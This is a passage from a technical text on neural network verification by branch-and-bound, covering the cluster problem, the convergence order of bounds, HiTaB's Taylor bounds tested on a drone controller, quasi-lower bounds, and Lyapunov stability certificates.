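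When we lower c until the margin is 0.0000681, a hundred times smaller, the formula gives 200 pieces, but halving needs 290, about eleven times as many as before. Of these 290, 142 touch the middle 1% of the interval.

### Tangents need one

Linear bounds do far better on the same network. The input of the first neuron, x + 1, is never negative, so any tangent can serve as its upper line. The input of the second, x − 1, is never positive, so any tangent can serve as its lower line. If the verifier draws both tangents at the midpoint, x = 0, it gets

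tanh(x + 1) ≤ 0.7616 + 0.42x and tanh(x − 1) ≥ −0.7616 + 0.42x.

In the bound for h, the two terms in x cancel, leaving h ≥ c − 1.52319. The right-hand side is the exact minimum of h, so a single bound verifies the whole interval for any positive margin.

The result depends partly on luck, because the tangents happen to touch the curves exactly where h is lowest. Suppose the verifier had first cut the interval at zero. On a box from 0 to w, the tangents at the midpoint give a bound about 0.16w² below the true minimum. On the box from 0 to 1, the bound is −0.140, so the verifier has to keep splitting until the box next to zero is 1/8 wide. The table compares the number of pieces:

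| Method | Margin 0.00681 | Margin 0.0000681 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 26 | 290 |
| Tangents, whole interval first | 1 | 1 |
| Tangents, after a cut at zero | 8 | 14 |

Even after the unlucky cut, a margin a hundred times smaller adds only six pieces. The error now shrinks with the square of the width, so dividing the margin by four requires only one more halving of the innermost box on each side of zero.

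### Order and pre-factor

Two numbers describe this difference. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, say that a family of bounds has convergence order β if some constant K exists such that, on every box of width w,

true minimum − lower bound ≤ K × w^β.

The constant K is the pre-factor. In the example, interval arithmetic has β = 1 and K = 0.42, while midpoint tangents have β = 2 and K = 0.16. A higher order matters most on small boxes. At w = 1/64, the error limit is 0.0066 for interval arithmetic and 0.00004 for midpoint tangents.

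Linear bounds on smooth activations generally have order two, as the w² in the chord gap formula suggests. *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* (Kumar and Bajaj, 2026) cites an earlier result that, for general smooth functions, no convex relaxation has a higher order as measured by the largest gap between the function and the relaxation.

### How many boxes cover the near-optimal points

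The theory comes from optimization, where the task is to find the minimum of a function f to within a tolerance ε. Suppose f has a single lowest point x* in the interior of the region and the search has already found it. The search still has to prove that no other point is lower by more than ε.

In the worst case, the bound on a box is wrong by the full K × w^β. The box around x* must then shrink to the width

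s = (ε/K)^(1/β)

before its error is down to ε. A box of this width can be discarded if f exceeds its minimum by more than ε everywhere on the box. Boxes that contain a point closer to the minimum than that may survive. The search may therefore have to cover the whole region of near-optimal points, where f is within ε of its minimum, with boxes of width s.

The size of that region depends on the curvature of f. With several inputs, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature, and its smallest eigenvalue λ₁ is the curvature in the flattest direction. If λ₁ is positive, f rises by at least about λ₁d²/2 at a small distance d from x*. The near-optimal region thus fits in a ball of radius √(2ε/λ₁). Its width is proportional to √ε, while the width of the boxes is proportional to ε^(1/β). With n inputs, the number of boxes is proportional to the ratio of these widths to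 the power n:

N ∝ ε^(n(1/2 − 1/β)).

For β = 1 this is ε^(−n/2), so making the tolerance a hundred times smaller multiplies the number of boxes by 10ⁿ, which is ten for one input and a million for six. For β = 2 the boxes and the region shrink at the same rate, so N does not depend on ε. For β = 3 the region shrinks faster than the boxes, so N eventually falls as ε decreases.

N counts only the boxes needed to cover the near-optimal region. The total also includes the larger boxes farther out, so the count for tangents after a cut at zero still grew from 8 to 14. For order two, the total over all distances from x* grows like log(1/ε).

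### From interval counts to a covering argument

Kearfott and Du first derived these rates for one variable in *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*. They halved intervals until all the remaining ones were narrower than a chosen width, then counted those that the bounds couldn't discard. For (x − 1)² on the interval from 0 to 2, a first-order bound left 22 intervals at a width of 0.01 and 8,192 at a width of 10⁻⁷. A second-order bound left six at every width. Each time the width fell by a factor of four, the first-order count doubled, from 64 to 128, 256 and 512, matching the predicted square-root growth.

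*The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization* (Du and Kearfott, 1994) extended the analysis to several variables. One test used a function of two variables with 15 critical points, two of which were its lowest points. As the final box width fell from 0.05 to 0.00625, the first-order count rose from 149 to 1,140, while the second-order count stayed between 23 and 29. The theory covers only the neighbourhood of one minimum, but it predicted the behaviour of the whole search well because the bounds quickly eliminated the regions between the minima.

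Later authors disagreed about whether order two is enough. *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction* (Neumaier, 2004) surveys ways to avoid the cluster problem. According to Wechsung and colleagues, Neumaier estimated the number of boxes by dividing the volume of the near-optimal region by the volume of a box. For β = 2 this estimate doesn't depend on ε, but it can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Schichl, Markót and Neumaier use a similar argument in *Exclusion regions for optimization problems* and conclude that avoiding the problem requires order three.

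Wechsung and colleagues found a flaw in comparing volumes, so they counted how many boxes it takes to cover the ball instead. The volume of a ball with radius 1 tends to zero as the dimension grows, and is only 0.026 in 20 dimensions, so comparing volumes would suggest that the cluster problem disappears when there are enough inputs. But nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, spread out in many directions, and the boxes have to cover all of it.

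### The pre-factor can matter as much as the order

For β = 2, one box of width √(ε/K) covers a ball of radius √(2ε/λ₁) if the box is at least as wide as the ball. This requires ε/K ≥ 8ε/λ₁, or

K ≤ λ₁/8.

The tolerance cancels out. If K is slightly larger, the ball sticks out through the faces of the central box, and one extra box on each of the 2n faces covers the rest. For still larger K, boxes are also needed along the edges where faces meet, and so on. The theorem of Wechsung and colleagues gives these upper limits:

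| Pre-factor K | Boxes for n inputs | Boxes for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| up to λ₁/8 | 1 | 1 |
| up to λ₁/4 | 1 + 2n | 21 |
| up to 3λ₁/8 | 1 + 2n² | 201 |
| up to λ₁/2 | about 4n³/3 for large n | 1,161 |
| just above 9λ₁/4 | 4^(n−1) × (4 + 2n) | 6.3 million |

So a second-order bound guarantees that a smaller tolerance won't increase the number of boxes around the minimum, but a large pre-factor K can still make that number exponential in n. This largely settles the disagreement. A third-order bound is one remedy, and a second-order bound with a small enough K is another.

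The two-neuron network lies exactly on the first threshold. Its second derivative at the minimum is 1.28, and an eighth of that, 0.16, equals the pre-factor of the tangent bounds. The theory therefore predicts one box when the minimum is at the centre, as the calculation found.

Most networks are less favourable, and a network with one input and one hidden layer is enough to show why. Each neuron adds positive or negative curvature to h, and λ₁ is the sum of these contributions. The relaxation makes an error at every neuron regardless of the sign, so K can be as large as an eighth of the sum of their absolute values. In the example, both neurons contribute +0.64, so nothing cancels. If one neuron contributed +5 and the other −4, λ₁ would be 1 but K could reach 9/8, nine times the threshold for a single box.

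Extra inputs tend to increase K as well. Wechsung and colleagues analyze αBB, a relaxation that subtracts a quadratic term from the function, with a coefficient α large enough to make the result convex, and show that K is at most αn/4. This bound stays at or below 9λ₁/4 only if α is at most 9λ₁/n, or about 0.011λ₁ for an image with 784 pixels. The true K may be smaller, since αn/4 is only an upper bound.

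### The margin takes the place of the tolerance

A verifier compares each lower bound with zero, rather than with the best value found so far as an optimizer does. If the margin m is positive, the verifier can therefore discard any box narrower than (m/K)^(1/β), which is the formula for s with m in place of ε.

The smallest boxes appear where h is between m and 2m. Elsewhere, the verifier can tolerate an error of more than 2m, so it needs less splitting. In the two-neuron network with the larger margin, h is below 2m for x between −0.103 and 0.103. With K = 0.42 and β = 1, the theory predicts boxes of width 0.016 on this stretch, so covering it takes 13 of them. In the actual run, 14 boxes touched it.

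If we replace ε with m, the number of boxes scales as m^(−n/2) for first-order bounds and does not depend on m near the minimum for second-order bounds. An optimizer's user chooses ε and can accept a larger one when the search takes too long. But the network and the property determine m, and the user can usually raise it only by verifying a weaker property, such as robustness for a smaller radius r.

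Two kinds of tolerance keep the number of boxes bounded as the margin m approaches zero. Charon stops when it tests a point where h is at most δ, so a margin far below δ need not produce boxes much smaller than a margin of δ would. A verifier that may approve a property failing by up to δ has m + δ of slack on every box. With either tolerance, there may still be too many boxes to process when the bounds are first-order and the network has many inputs.

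### Minima on the edge of the input box

The square root in these formulas comes from assuming that h is flat at its lowest point, as any smooth function is at an interior minimum. Robustness queries often have their minimum on the boundary of the box instead. Each pixel can vary only within a short interval, and if the slope of h with respect to a pixel keeps the same sign over the whole box, h is lowest when that pixel is at one of its limits. If this is true of every pixel, the minimum is at a corner.

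First-order bounds may be enough in this situation. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) considers minima from which f rises at a rate of at least L in every permitted direction, with distance measured as the sum of the changes in all inputs. The width of the near-optimal region is then proportional to ε rather than √ε. First-order boxes shrink at the same rate, so the number needed to cover the region doesn't depend on ε. A single box is enough if K is at most L/4.

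The two-neuron network shows the effect if x ranges from 1/2 to 1. The minimum is now at x = 1/2, where h has a slope of 0.61. With c = 1.37408 the margin is again 0.00681, and interval arithmetic needs 5 pieces. With a margin a hundred times smaller it needs 12 pieces, compared with 290 when the minimum was in the interior. The pieces double in width with each step away from the minimum, because h rises faster than the error of the bound.

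The number of remaining intervals depends on the slope at the minimum, which can be zero even when the minimum is at the edge. Kearfott and Du tested both cases with (x − 1)² and a first-order bound. On the interval from 1 to 3, where the slope at the left-end minimum is zero, the number of remaining intervals grew from 11 to 4,096. On the interval from 1.01 to 5, where the slope at the left end is 0.02, the count rose from 10 to 51 and then stopped growing. With such a small slope, the function looks almost flat until the intervals are very short.

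In an image, some pixels may have their best value at a limit, with a clear slope there, while others have it between their limits. If k inputs are in the second group, the near-optimal region is about √ε wide in k directions and about ε wide in the rest. With first-order bounds, the number of boxes then grows as ε^(−k/2) instead of ε^(−n/2). For bounds of order above one, Kannan and Barton prove that a non-zero gradient at the minimum removes one dimension from the exponent. Neither result makes 784 pixels easy to handle, because a few pixels with very small slopes make L tiny, and when K is large compared with L, the number of boxes is again exponential in n.

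A function can also rise with nonzero slope in every direction from a minimum that isn't at the edge. Requirements of the form "A or B" use the larger of two functions, and the lowest point of this maximum may be a V-shaped kink where the two functions cross. Kannan and Barton's analysis also covers such points, and first-order bounds can again be enough.

Constraints other than input limits can create a second cluster of boxes outside the permitted region. Kannan and Barton show that boxes may pile up around points that narrowly violate a constraint but have a low value of f, because the relaxed constraints don't exclude those points until the boxes are small. A verifier that splits neurons and keeps the splits as constraints could have the same problem, though Kannan and Barton's formulas are for boxes in the input space.

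### Order three, and cutting out the minimum

Optimization solvers still face the cluster problem. *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (2026) notes that standard relaxations can produce many small boxes near a minimum, and that developers usually add methods that tighten the variables' ranges. Using bounds of order three or treating the area around the minimum separately addresses the problem more directly.

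Kumar and Bajaj construct a third-order lower bound from the value, gradient and Hessian of f at one point of the box. They take the second-order Taylor expansion at that point and subtract Θd³/6, where d is the distance from the point and Θ is an upper bound on the rate at which the Hessian can change. The result lies below f and has an error proportional to w³, but it is not convex, so its minimum can be hard to find. They therefore choose Θ large enough to make the function concave along every input, so that its minimum is at a corner of the box.

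This step fails at the kind of minimum that causes clusters. The cubic term has no curvature at d = 0, so no choice of Θ can make the function concave there if f curves upwards. Take f(y) = y² on the interval from −1 to 1, expanded at zero. Kumar and Bajaj's condition allows Θ = 0.6, which gives 0.9 at both corners, although the true minimum is 0. A verifier using this rule would wrongly conclude that y² − 0.5 is positive everywhere. In tests on 130 problems, their method needed fewer boxes and less time than αBB, but those savings don't show that it is safe for verification. A sound version would have to find the minimum of the cubic function another way.

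The alternative is to stop splitting near the minimum. Schichl and colleagues construct exclusion regions, which surround a known local minimum and provably contain no other, so the search can remove the whole region at once. The two-neuron network allows a very simple version of this. Both terms of h are convex on the interval from −1 to 1, so h is too, and its slope at zero is zero. Its minimum on this interval is therefore h(0) = 0.00681, and no splitting is needed. Puranik and Sahinidis list exclusion regions along with back-boxing and ε-inflation, which also build a box around a solution already found.

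### When the formulas don't apply

All these counts are worst-case upper limits. Du and Kearfott stress that a first-order bound "may" produce a cluster, since a bound that happens to be exact produces none. The formulas describe only the neighbourhood of the minimum and become accurate as ε tends to zero, but Kannan and Barton find that they can give reasonable estimates for ε as large as 0.1.

The assumption that the minimum is at the centre of its box is harder to justify. Halving can easily put the minimum on a boundary, as the cut at zero did. With n inputs, it may end up at a corner shared by 2ⁿ boxes, none of which can be discarded until it is small. With ten inputs, 1,024 boxes would share that corner, even if K is below λ₁/8. Back-boxing and ε-inflation can avoid this by placing a box around the minimum. If h has several lowest points, each has its own cluster of boxes, and the total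 is the sum of the cluster counts.

The formulas also require λ₁ to be positive, but for many networks it is zero. Suppose h behaves like m + x⁴ near its minimum. The near-optimal region then has a width proportional to m^(1/4), while second-order boxes have a width proportional to m^(1/2). The number of boxes therefore grows as m^(−1/4), so a margin a hundred times smaller needs about three times as many. Du and Kearfott recommend at least order three when the Hessian is singular, and Schichl and colleagues know of no technique that removes the cluster in this case.

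A network can be flat in some directions. If its first layer has 100 neurons and its input has 784 pixels, at least 684 independent combinations of pixel changes leave all the neurons' inputs unchanged. An interior minimum then lies on a flat surface of equally low points, and λ₁ is zero. The surface doesn't shrink with the margin, so even the number of second-order boxes grows as the margin falls. Splitting the neurons' intervals instead of the input avoids cutting along these flat directions.

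At a tie, the required width is zero regardless of the order and pre-factor. If the user knows where the tie is, as with the Lyapunov functions discussed later, the verifier can treat that point separately. For properties with a positive margin, K and λ₁ are rarely known for a trained network, so the HiTaB experiments in the next section count the boxes directly.

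## HiTaB: how many boxes sharper bounds save

A bound that uses more information about a network's shape lies closer to the true minimum, so the search needs fewer boxes, but each box takes longer to process. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures both effects on a tanh network that steers a simulated drone. Its method, HiTaB, needed 7.6 times fewer boxes than its closest competitor at a tolerance of 0.01 and 3.7 times fewer at the stricter tolerance of 0.001, where it saved almost no time.

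### Three bounds around one point

HiTaB evaluates the network at the centre x₀ of a region and bounds how much the output can change elsewhere in it. Entesari and Fazlyab bound a maximum from above, so the formulas below mirror theirs to bound the minimum of h from below over a ball of radius ρ. They use three constants that hold for all inputs: L₁ bounds the slope of h, L₂ its curvature, and L₃ the rate at which the curvature changes. At x₀, g is the length of the gradient and κ is the strongest downward curvature, or zero if h does not curve downwards in any direction.

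- Value bound: h(x₀) − L₁ρ
- Gradient bound: h(x₀) − gρ − L₂ρ²/2
- Hessian bound: h(x₀) − gρ − κρ²/2 − L₃ρ³/6

The paper calls these the zeroth-, first- and second-order bounds, after the highest derivative each uses. These numbers differ from the convergence orders in the last section. The zeroth-order bound, which ReachLipBnB uses, has convergence order one, and the first-order bound has convergence order two.

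Subtracting one formula from the next shows that the gradient bound is at least as tight as the value bound when ρ ≤ 2(L₁ − g)/L₂, and that the Hessian bound is at least as tight as the gradient bound when ρ ≤ 3(L₂ − κ)/L₃. On larger regions, the term with the highest power of ρ can dominate, so the simpler bound may be tighter. HiTaB therefore computes all three bounds and keeps the tightest, which adds almost no computation once it has the Hessian.

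For the two-neuron network, adding up the largest derivatives of the two tanh neurons gives L₁ = 2, L₂ = 1.54 and L₃ = 4. At x = 0 the slope is zero and h curves upwards, so g and κ are both zero. The thresholds are then 2.6 and 1.15, and the Hessian bound is the tightest of the three even on the whole interval from −1 to 1. The table shows how far from zero each bound can prove h > 0 with a single box centred there:

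| Bound | Margin 0.00681 | Margin 0.0000681 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.0034 | 0.000034 |
| Gradient | 0.094 | 0.0094 |
| Hessian | 0.217 | 0.047 |

When the margin is a hundred times smaller, the box must shrink by a factor of 100, 10 or 4.6.

Branch-and-bound uses boxes instead of balls, which weakens the Hessian bound. Entesari and Fazlyab rescale the box to a cube and enclose the cube in a ball, which multiplies the curvature term by the number of inputs n. On a stretched box, this treats every side as if it were as long as the longest. For example, if a box with six inputs has three half-widths of 1 and three of 1/2, and h curves equally in all directions, the Hessian bound multiplies the curvature by 6, while the gradient bound multiplies L₂ by only 3.75, the sum of the squared half-widths. If L₂ is close to the true curvature, the gradient bound is tighter on such a box, however small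 the box is.

### Curvature constants, layer by layer

Earlier methods could compute L₁ and L₂ for a deep network. Entesari and Fazlyab add a rule for L₃, which they believe is the first practical one. The rule works from input to output, combining the bounds for the layers so far with those of the next layer.

The rule is easiest to read with one neuron per layer. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ limit the first three derivatives of the layers so far, and let B₁, B₂ and B₃ do the same for the next layer. By the chain rule, the limits for both together are

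- slope: B₁A₁
- curvature: B₂A₁² + B₁A₂
- change of curvature: B₃A₁³ + 3B₂A₁A₂ + B₁A₃.

For wide layers the theorem has the same kinds of terms, with matrix norms in place of single weights and a sum over the neurons of the previous layer. A tanh neuron with input weight v has B₁ = |v|, B₂ = 0.77v² and B₃ = 2|v|³. Applying the rule repeatedly gives these constants, where the last column is the largest radius at which the Hessian bound is sure to be at least as tight as the gradient bound, assuming κ = 0:

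| Weights | Hidden layers | L₂ | L₃ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.54 | 5.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.31 | 11.3 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.1 | 16 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 18.5 | 217 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 86 | 2,140 | 0.12 |

With weights of 1, L₂ grows linearly with depth and L₃ quadratically. Wei and colleagues prove the same rates for networks of any width whose hidden layers can't stretch distances. They also computed L₂ for randomly initialized tanh networks with two inputs and 16 neurons per layer. As depth increased from two layers to five, L₂ rose much faster in ordinary networks than in networks with this constraint.

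Training a network under such a limit makes it less expressive. Scaling a network down is not a substitute. Wei and colleagues point out that scaling shrinks the output along with the error, so with a fixed tolerance the search looks faster only because it is less precise relative to the output.

A large L₃ does less harm than a large L₁. In the Hessian bound, L₃ multiplies only the cubic term, which decreases quickly as boxes shrink, while L₁ multiplies the whole error of the value bound.

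### The drone experiment

The drone in Entesari and Fazlyab's test has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. They trained its controller, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, to imitate a slower controller that plans ahead by optimization and steers the drone to a target around two spherical obstacles. Starting from a box of initial states, they enclosed all the states the drone could reach at each of ten steps, which together cover one second of flight. Each enclosure requires solving several optimization problems, one for each direction in which the set needs a limit.

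Both methods used the same branch-and-bound search, taken from ReachLipBnB, and ran on a CPU. The competing method uses the gradient bound in the form developed in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs, and the last column divides the mean time by the mean number of branches:

| Tolerance | Bound | Branches | Running time | Time per branch |
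|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient | 908,000 ± 36,500 | 320 ± 13 s | 0.35 ms |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 ± 9,300 | 109 ± 12 s | 0.91 ms |
| 0.001 | Gradient | 1,613,000 ± 113,800 | 555 ± 45 s | 0.34 ms |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 ± 26,400 | 531 ± 37 s | 1.22 ms |

At 0.01, HiTaB was about three times as fast. At 0.001 the difference of 24 seconds is smaller than either standard deviation.

HiTaB's lead halved under the stricter tolerance, even though Entesari and Fazlyab's expectation that higher derivatives help most on small boxes implies that it should have grown. This may be because the competing method uses curvature limits for each region, which can tighten as the boxes shrink, whereas HiTaB computes L₂ and L₃ once for the whole network.

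### Observed and predicted growth

Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplied the number of branches by 1.8 for the gradient bound and by 3.6 for HiTaB. With six inputs, the cluster formula predicts a factor of 1,000 around an interior minimum for order one. For order two, the total should grow like log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction adds roughly the same number of boxes. The measured increases were 705,000 branches for the gradient bound and 315,000 for HiTaB.

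These numbers fit order two much better than order one, but two tolerances are too few to confirm logarithmic growth. The tolerance also changes the problems, because each step starts from the set computed in the previous one, and a looser tolerance makes that set slightly larger. If the same increases continued, a tolerance of 0.0001 would take 2.3 million branches with the gradient bound and 750,000 with HiTaB. At the latest times per branch, HiTaB would be slower, taking about 920 seconds compared with 800 for the gradient bound.

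HiTaB's Hessian bound has order two, although its remainder is cubic, because the formula minimizes the slope term and the curvature term separately. On a short box from 0 to w in the two-neuron network, h slopes down towards zero and curves upwards at the midpoint. The slope term subtracts the full descent, but the bound leaves out the upward curvature that slows the descent. The result is about 0.16w² below the true minimum, the same error as midpoint tangents have. The gradient bound is about 0.35w² below. The Hessian bound's error is cubic only on a box centred on the minimum.

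Minimizing both terms together would restore order three, but that is itself a hard problem when h curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Entesari and Fazlyab tried tighter numerical procedures and found the gains modest for the extra computing time.

HiTaB therefore mainly reduces the pre-factor K. For order two, the number of boxes near a minimum is proportional to K^(n/2), which is K³ for six inputs. Halving K would divide that number by eight, close to the 7.6-fold saving at the looser tolerance.

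### The order of each bounding method

On networks with smooth activations, the usual methods have these convergence orders:

| Bound | Order |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 |
| Value bound with a Lipschitz constant | 1 |
| Linear relaxation, with lines redrawn for each box | 2 |
| McCormick and αBB relaxations | 2 |
| Gradient bound | 2 |
| Hessian bound as HiTaB computes it | 2 |
| Taylor model of degree q | at least q + 1 |

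McCormick relaxations enclose a function between a convex one and a concave one. *Tighter McCormick Relaxations through Subgradient Propagation* (2017) describes how a program builds them step by step, starting from the inputs and applying a rule for each sum, product or composition. *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017) cites the result that both McCormick and αBB relaxations have order two.

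A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remainder. *Convergence analysis of Taylor models and McCormick-Taylor models* proves that the convergence order is q + 1 under mild assumptions and shows by examples that this order can't be improved in general. A verifier still has to find the polynomial's minimum on the box, and HiTaB loses an order at this step.

### Whether order two survives many layers

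A deep network composes many functions, so an accurate relaxation of each neuron need not give an accurate bound on the network's output. *Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations*, by Bompadre and Mitsos, shows that the convergence order of a composite function's relaxation depends on the orders for its parts. Unless the parts have relaxations of high order, the composite relaxation is not guaranteed a higher order than the underlying interval bounds.

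For smooth activations, the error remains second order in deeper networks. On an input box of width w, the pre-activation interval of a neuron in the second layer is at most Cw wide for some constant C, so the two lines around that neuron's activation have an error proportional to (Cw)². The errors from the first layer are also proportional to w², and the weights and slopes multiply them by fixed factors. The sum is therefore proportional to w², and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Even plain interval arithmetic is good enough for the pre-activation intervals, because C only has to be finite. However, each layer increases the constant in front of w², just as L₂ and L₃ grew with depth.

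*Relaxation via Separable Estimators* proves a theorem of this kind for its own relaxations. They keep order two when composed with any function that has a Lipschitz continuous derivative and is monotonic, convex or concave. Tanh and sigmoid are monotonic, so they qualify. GELU is none of the three overall, but it is either monotonic or convex on every interval shorter than about 0.66, so it meets the condition once the boxes are small. Taking the minimum over wrong classes in a robustness query is another composition. *Mccormick Relaxations*, a conference abstract, reports that relaxations of a minimum can even gain in order.

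The order of a sum is the lowest order among its terms. If a verifier encloses even one neuron between two horizontal lines, that neuron's error is proportional to w, and the whole bound generally drops to order one. The same happens if the verifier fixes a line's slope in advance and that slope doesn't approach the curve's slope as the interval shrinks.

### Replacing curves with tangents

Optimizers often replace a convex relaxation with one of its tangents, because a linear function is easier to minimize. *Convergence of Subtangent-Based Relaxations of Nonlinear Programs* (2019) restates a theorem by Khan that this preserves second-order convergence if the tangent point stays within a fixed central portion of each box, such as the middle 90%. The midpoint always meets this condition. The article extends the result to the maximum of several tangents, if at least one touches the relaxation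 in the central portion.

A simple example shows why taking the tangent at the edge can be a problem. Let the function be zero on the interval from 0 to w, with w below 1, and let its convex relaxation be the larger of −x and −w². The relaxation is at most w² below the function. If w is below 1/2, the relaxation's tangent at the midpoint is the constant −w², which has the same maximum error. The tangent at x = 0 is −x, which falls to −w at the other end, so its maximum error is first order in w rather than second.

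The kink in the relaxation causes this problem. Khan also shows that the tangent point may lie anywhere in the box if the relaxations are smooth in a suitably uniform way. On an interval of width w, a tangent to tanh itself has an error of at most 0.38w² wherever it touches the curve, compared with 0.096w² if it touches at the midpoint. Moving the tangent point away from the midpoint therefore increases the constant by up to a factor of four, but the order of convergence remains two.

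### Worst-case counts

The depth limit that Wei and colleagues prove for the value bound also limits the number of boxes, and they add a second limit for the gradient bound. For a cube with sides of length 1, n inputs and a tolerance δ, the number of boxes is at most of the order of

- (√n · L₁/δ)ⁿ with the value bound
- (n · L₂/δ)^(n/2) with the gradient bound.

With four inputs, L₁ = L₂ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the two counts are 16 trillion and 16 million. Making δ ten times smaller multiplies the first by 10,000 and the second by 100. Both counts, like Charon's depth limit, are for a search that discards nothing early. For the drone's six inputs, the number of boxes can grow a thousandfold under the second formula when the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

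They give no such count for their Hessian bound. That bound subtracts a term for every entry of the Hessian, whatever the entry's sign, so the bound's error is proportional to w² even on a box centred on a minimum. A worst-case count based on it would have the same exponent, n/2, and differ only in the constant.

### Order three from bounds that may be false

*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) reaches order three by using a weaker kind of lower bound. A quasi-lower bound only has to be correct on boxes that contain a lowest point of the whole region, and it may be too high on other boxes. An optimizer can still safely discard a box whose quasi-lower bound is higher than a value already found, because that box can't contain a lowest point.

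The relaxed requirement lets the algorithm assume that each box contains a minimum and use what follows. At a minimum inside the region the gradient is zero, so h rises from there by at most L₂ρ²/2 on the way to the centre of the box. This gives the quasi-lower bound

h(x₀) − L₂ρ²/2,

which has order two but needs no derivatives of h at x₀, and is never below the gradient bound. In the two-neuron network, on a short box from 0 to w, it is about 0.03w² below the true minimum, compared with 0.35w² for the gradient bound.

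The order-three version also uses the fact that h can't curve downwards at such a minimum. If the Hessian at the centre has an eigenvalue below −L₃ρ, the box contains no minimum and the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, the algorithm adds to h a quadratic term just strong enough to make the sum convex around the box, then minimizes the sum with a few Newton steps. The quadratic term introduces an error of at most 3L₃ρ³. Close to a minimum where h curves upwards in every direction, the algorithm doesn't need this term and the bound is exact.

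Dym recommends the order-three bound only when ρ is at most L₂/(6L₃), since the order-two bound is usually tighter on larger boxes. On nine standard test functions, none of them neural networks, combining the two bounds was sometimes much faster. The combination minimized the Goldstein–Price function to within 10⁻⁸ in 82 seconds, compared with 2,608 seconds for the order-two bound alone and 2,659 for αBB. On the Camelback function it took 0.6 seconds, twice as long as the order-two bound alone. On the four functions with four or more inputs, no method reached 10⁻⁸ accuracy within an hour.

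A verifier could use quasi-lower bounds to prove h > 0. If every box has a positive quasi-lower bound, the verifier discards them all. One of those boxes contains the point where h is lowest, and the bound for that box is correct, so the margin is positive. The proof covers only the region as a whole, since an individual box's bound might be false.

The bigger obstacle is a minimum on the edge of the input box, where the gradient need not be zero. Dym adapts the order-two version to this case by testing a point on the edge whenever a box touches it, but leaves an order-three version for future work.

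### Fewer boxes against more work per box

Wei and colleagues compared the value bound alone with a combination of all three bounds on a graphics processor. The task was to show that a network with 128 tanh neurons is positive outside a small region around a resting point, one of the conditions for a Lyapunov function. The tolerance was 10⁻⁶:

| System | Inputs | Value bound only | All three bounds |
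|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | more than 4 hours | 0.35 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | more than 12 hours | 9 s |

With two inputs, the extra derivatives doubled the time, but with four, only the runs that used them produced an answer. Most of this gain probably comes from moving from order one to order two, which the gradient bound achieves alone, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the gradient and Hessian bounds. HiTaB's experiment does, and switching from the gradient bound to the Hessian bound cut the time by at most a factor of three.

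The number of inputs also affects how much computation each box requires. Wei and colleagues estimate that computing the gradient multiplies the work per box by n and computing the Hessian multiplies it by n². For the Hessian, that is 64 for the robot arm and more than 600,000 for a 784-pixel image, although backpropagation would reduce both factors. When the full Hessian takes too long to compute, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest estimating its extreme eigenvalue from products of the Hessian with a few vectors. This estimate can fall short of the true eigenvalue, so a sound verifier would have to add an allowance for the error. In their experiment, using the full six-by-six matrix was faster. A version of HiTaB for graphics processors, which they name as future work, could change that result.

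## Neural Lyapunov functions: a property whose margin is zero at one point

Users usually can't tell before running a verifier whether a property's margin is zero. Stability certificates for controlled systems are an exception, because their conditions always hold with equality at the system's resting point, and the user knows where that point is. Splitting can't finish there, but a short calculation can often prove the conditions near that point and complete the proof without a tolerance.

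### What a Lyapunov function certifies

Let x be the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The state changes at the rate f(x), where f includes the effect of the controller. At an equilibrium f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. We measure x from the equilibrium, so f(0) = 0. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system settles at the equilibrium.

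A Lyapunov function V works like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. It has to meet two conditions:

1. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
2. V falls along every trajectory, except at the equilibrium itself.

Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x), so the second condition requires V̇(x) < 0 for every x other than 0. Suppose the set of states with V ≤ c (a level set) lies well inside the region the verifier has checked, and both conditions hold on it. Then every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to the equilibrium, which is therefore asymptotically stable. A neural Lyapunov function is a network trained to meet the two conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then has to prove them for all the states in between.

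With h = −V̇, the second condition has the familiar form h(x) > 0. But f(0) = 0, so h(0) = 0 for any V. The condition excludes x = 0, so unlike a property with an ordinary tie, it can be true. Excluding that point doesn't help a verifier, though, because h is still arbitrarily close to zero near it. Discrete-time systems have the same problem, because at the equilibrium the next state equals the current one and V doesn't change.

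### Boxes shrinking towards the origin

Take a system with one state variable that drifts away from zero at the rate x, and a controller with a single tanh neuron that pushes back:

f(x) = x − 2 tanh(x).

Near zero f is close to −x, so the system returns to the origin. It has two other equilibria, at about ±1.915. With V(x) = x²/2, the function to verify is

h(x) = x (2 tanh(x) − x),

which is positive for every x between −1.915 and 1.915 except zero. On a box from 0 to w, interval arithmetic multiplies the range of x by the range of the bracket and gets the lower bound −w²:

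| Box | Lower bound on h | h at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.212 |
| 0 to 1/2 | −0.25 | 0.060 |
| 0 to 1/4 | −0.0625 | 0.0155 |
| 0 to 1/8 | −0.0156 | 0.0039 |
| 0 to 1/1024 | −0.00000095 | 0.00000024 |

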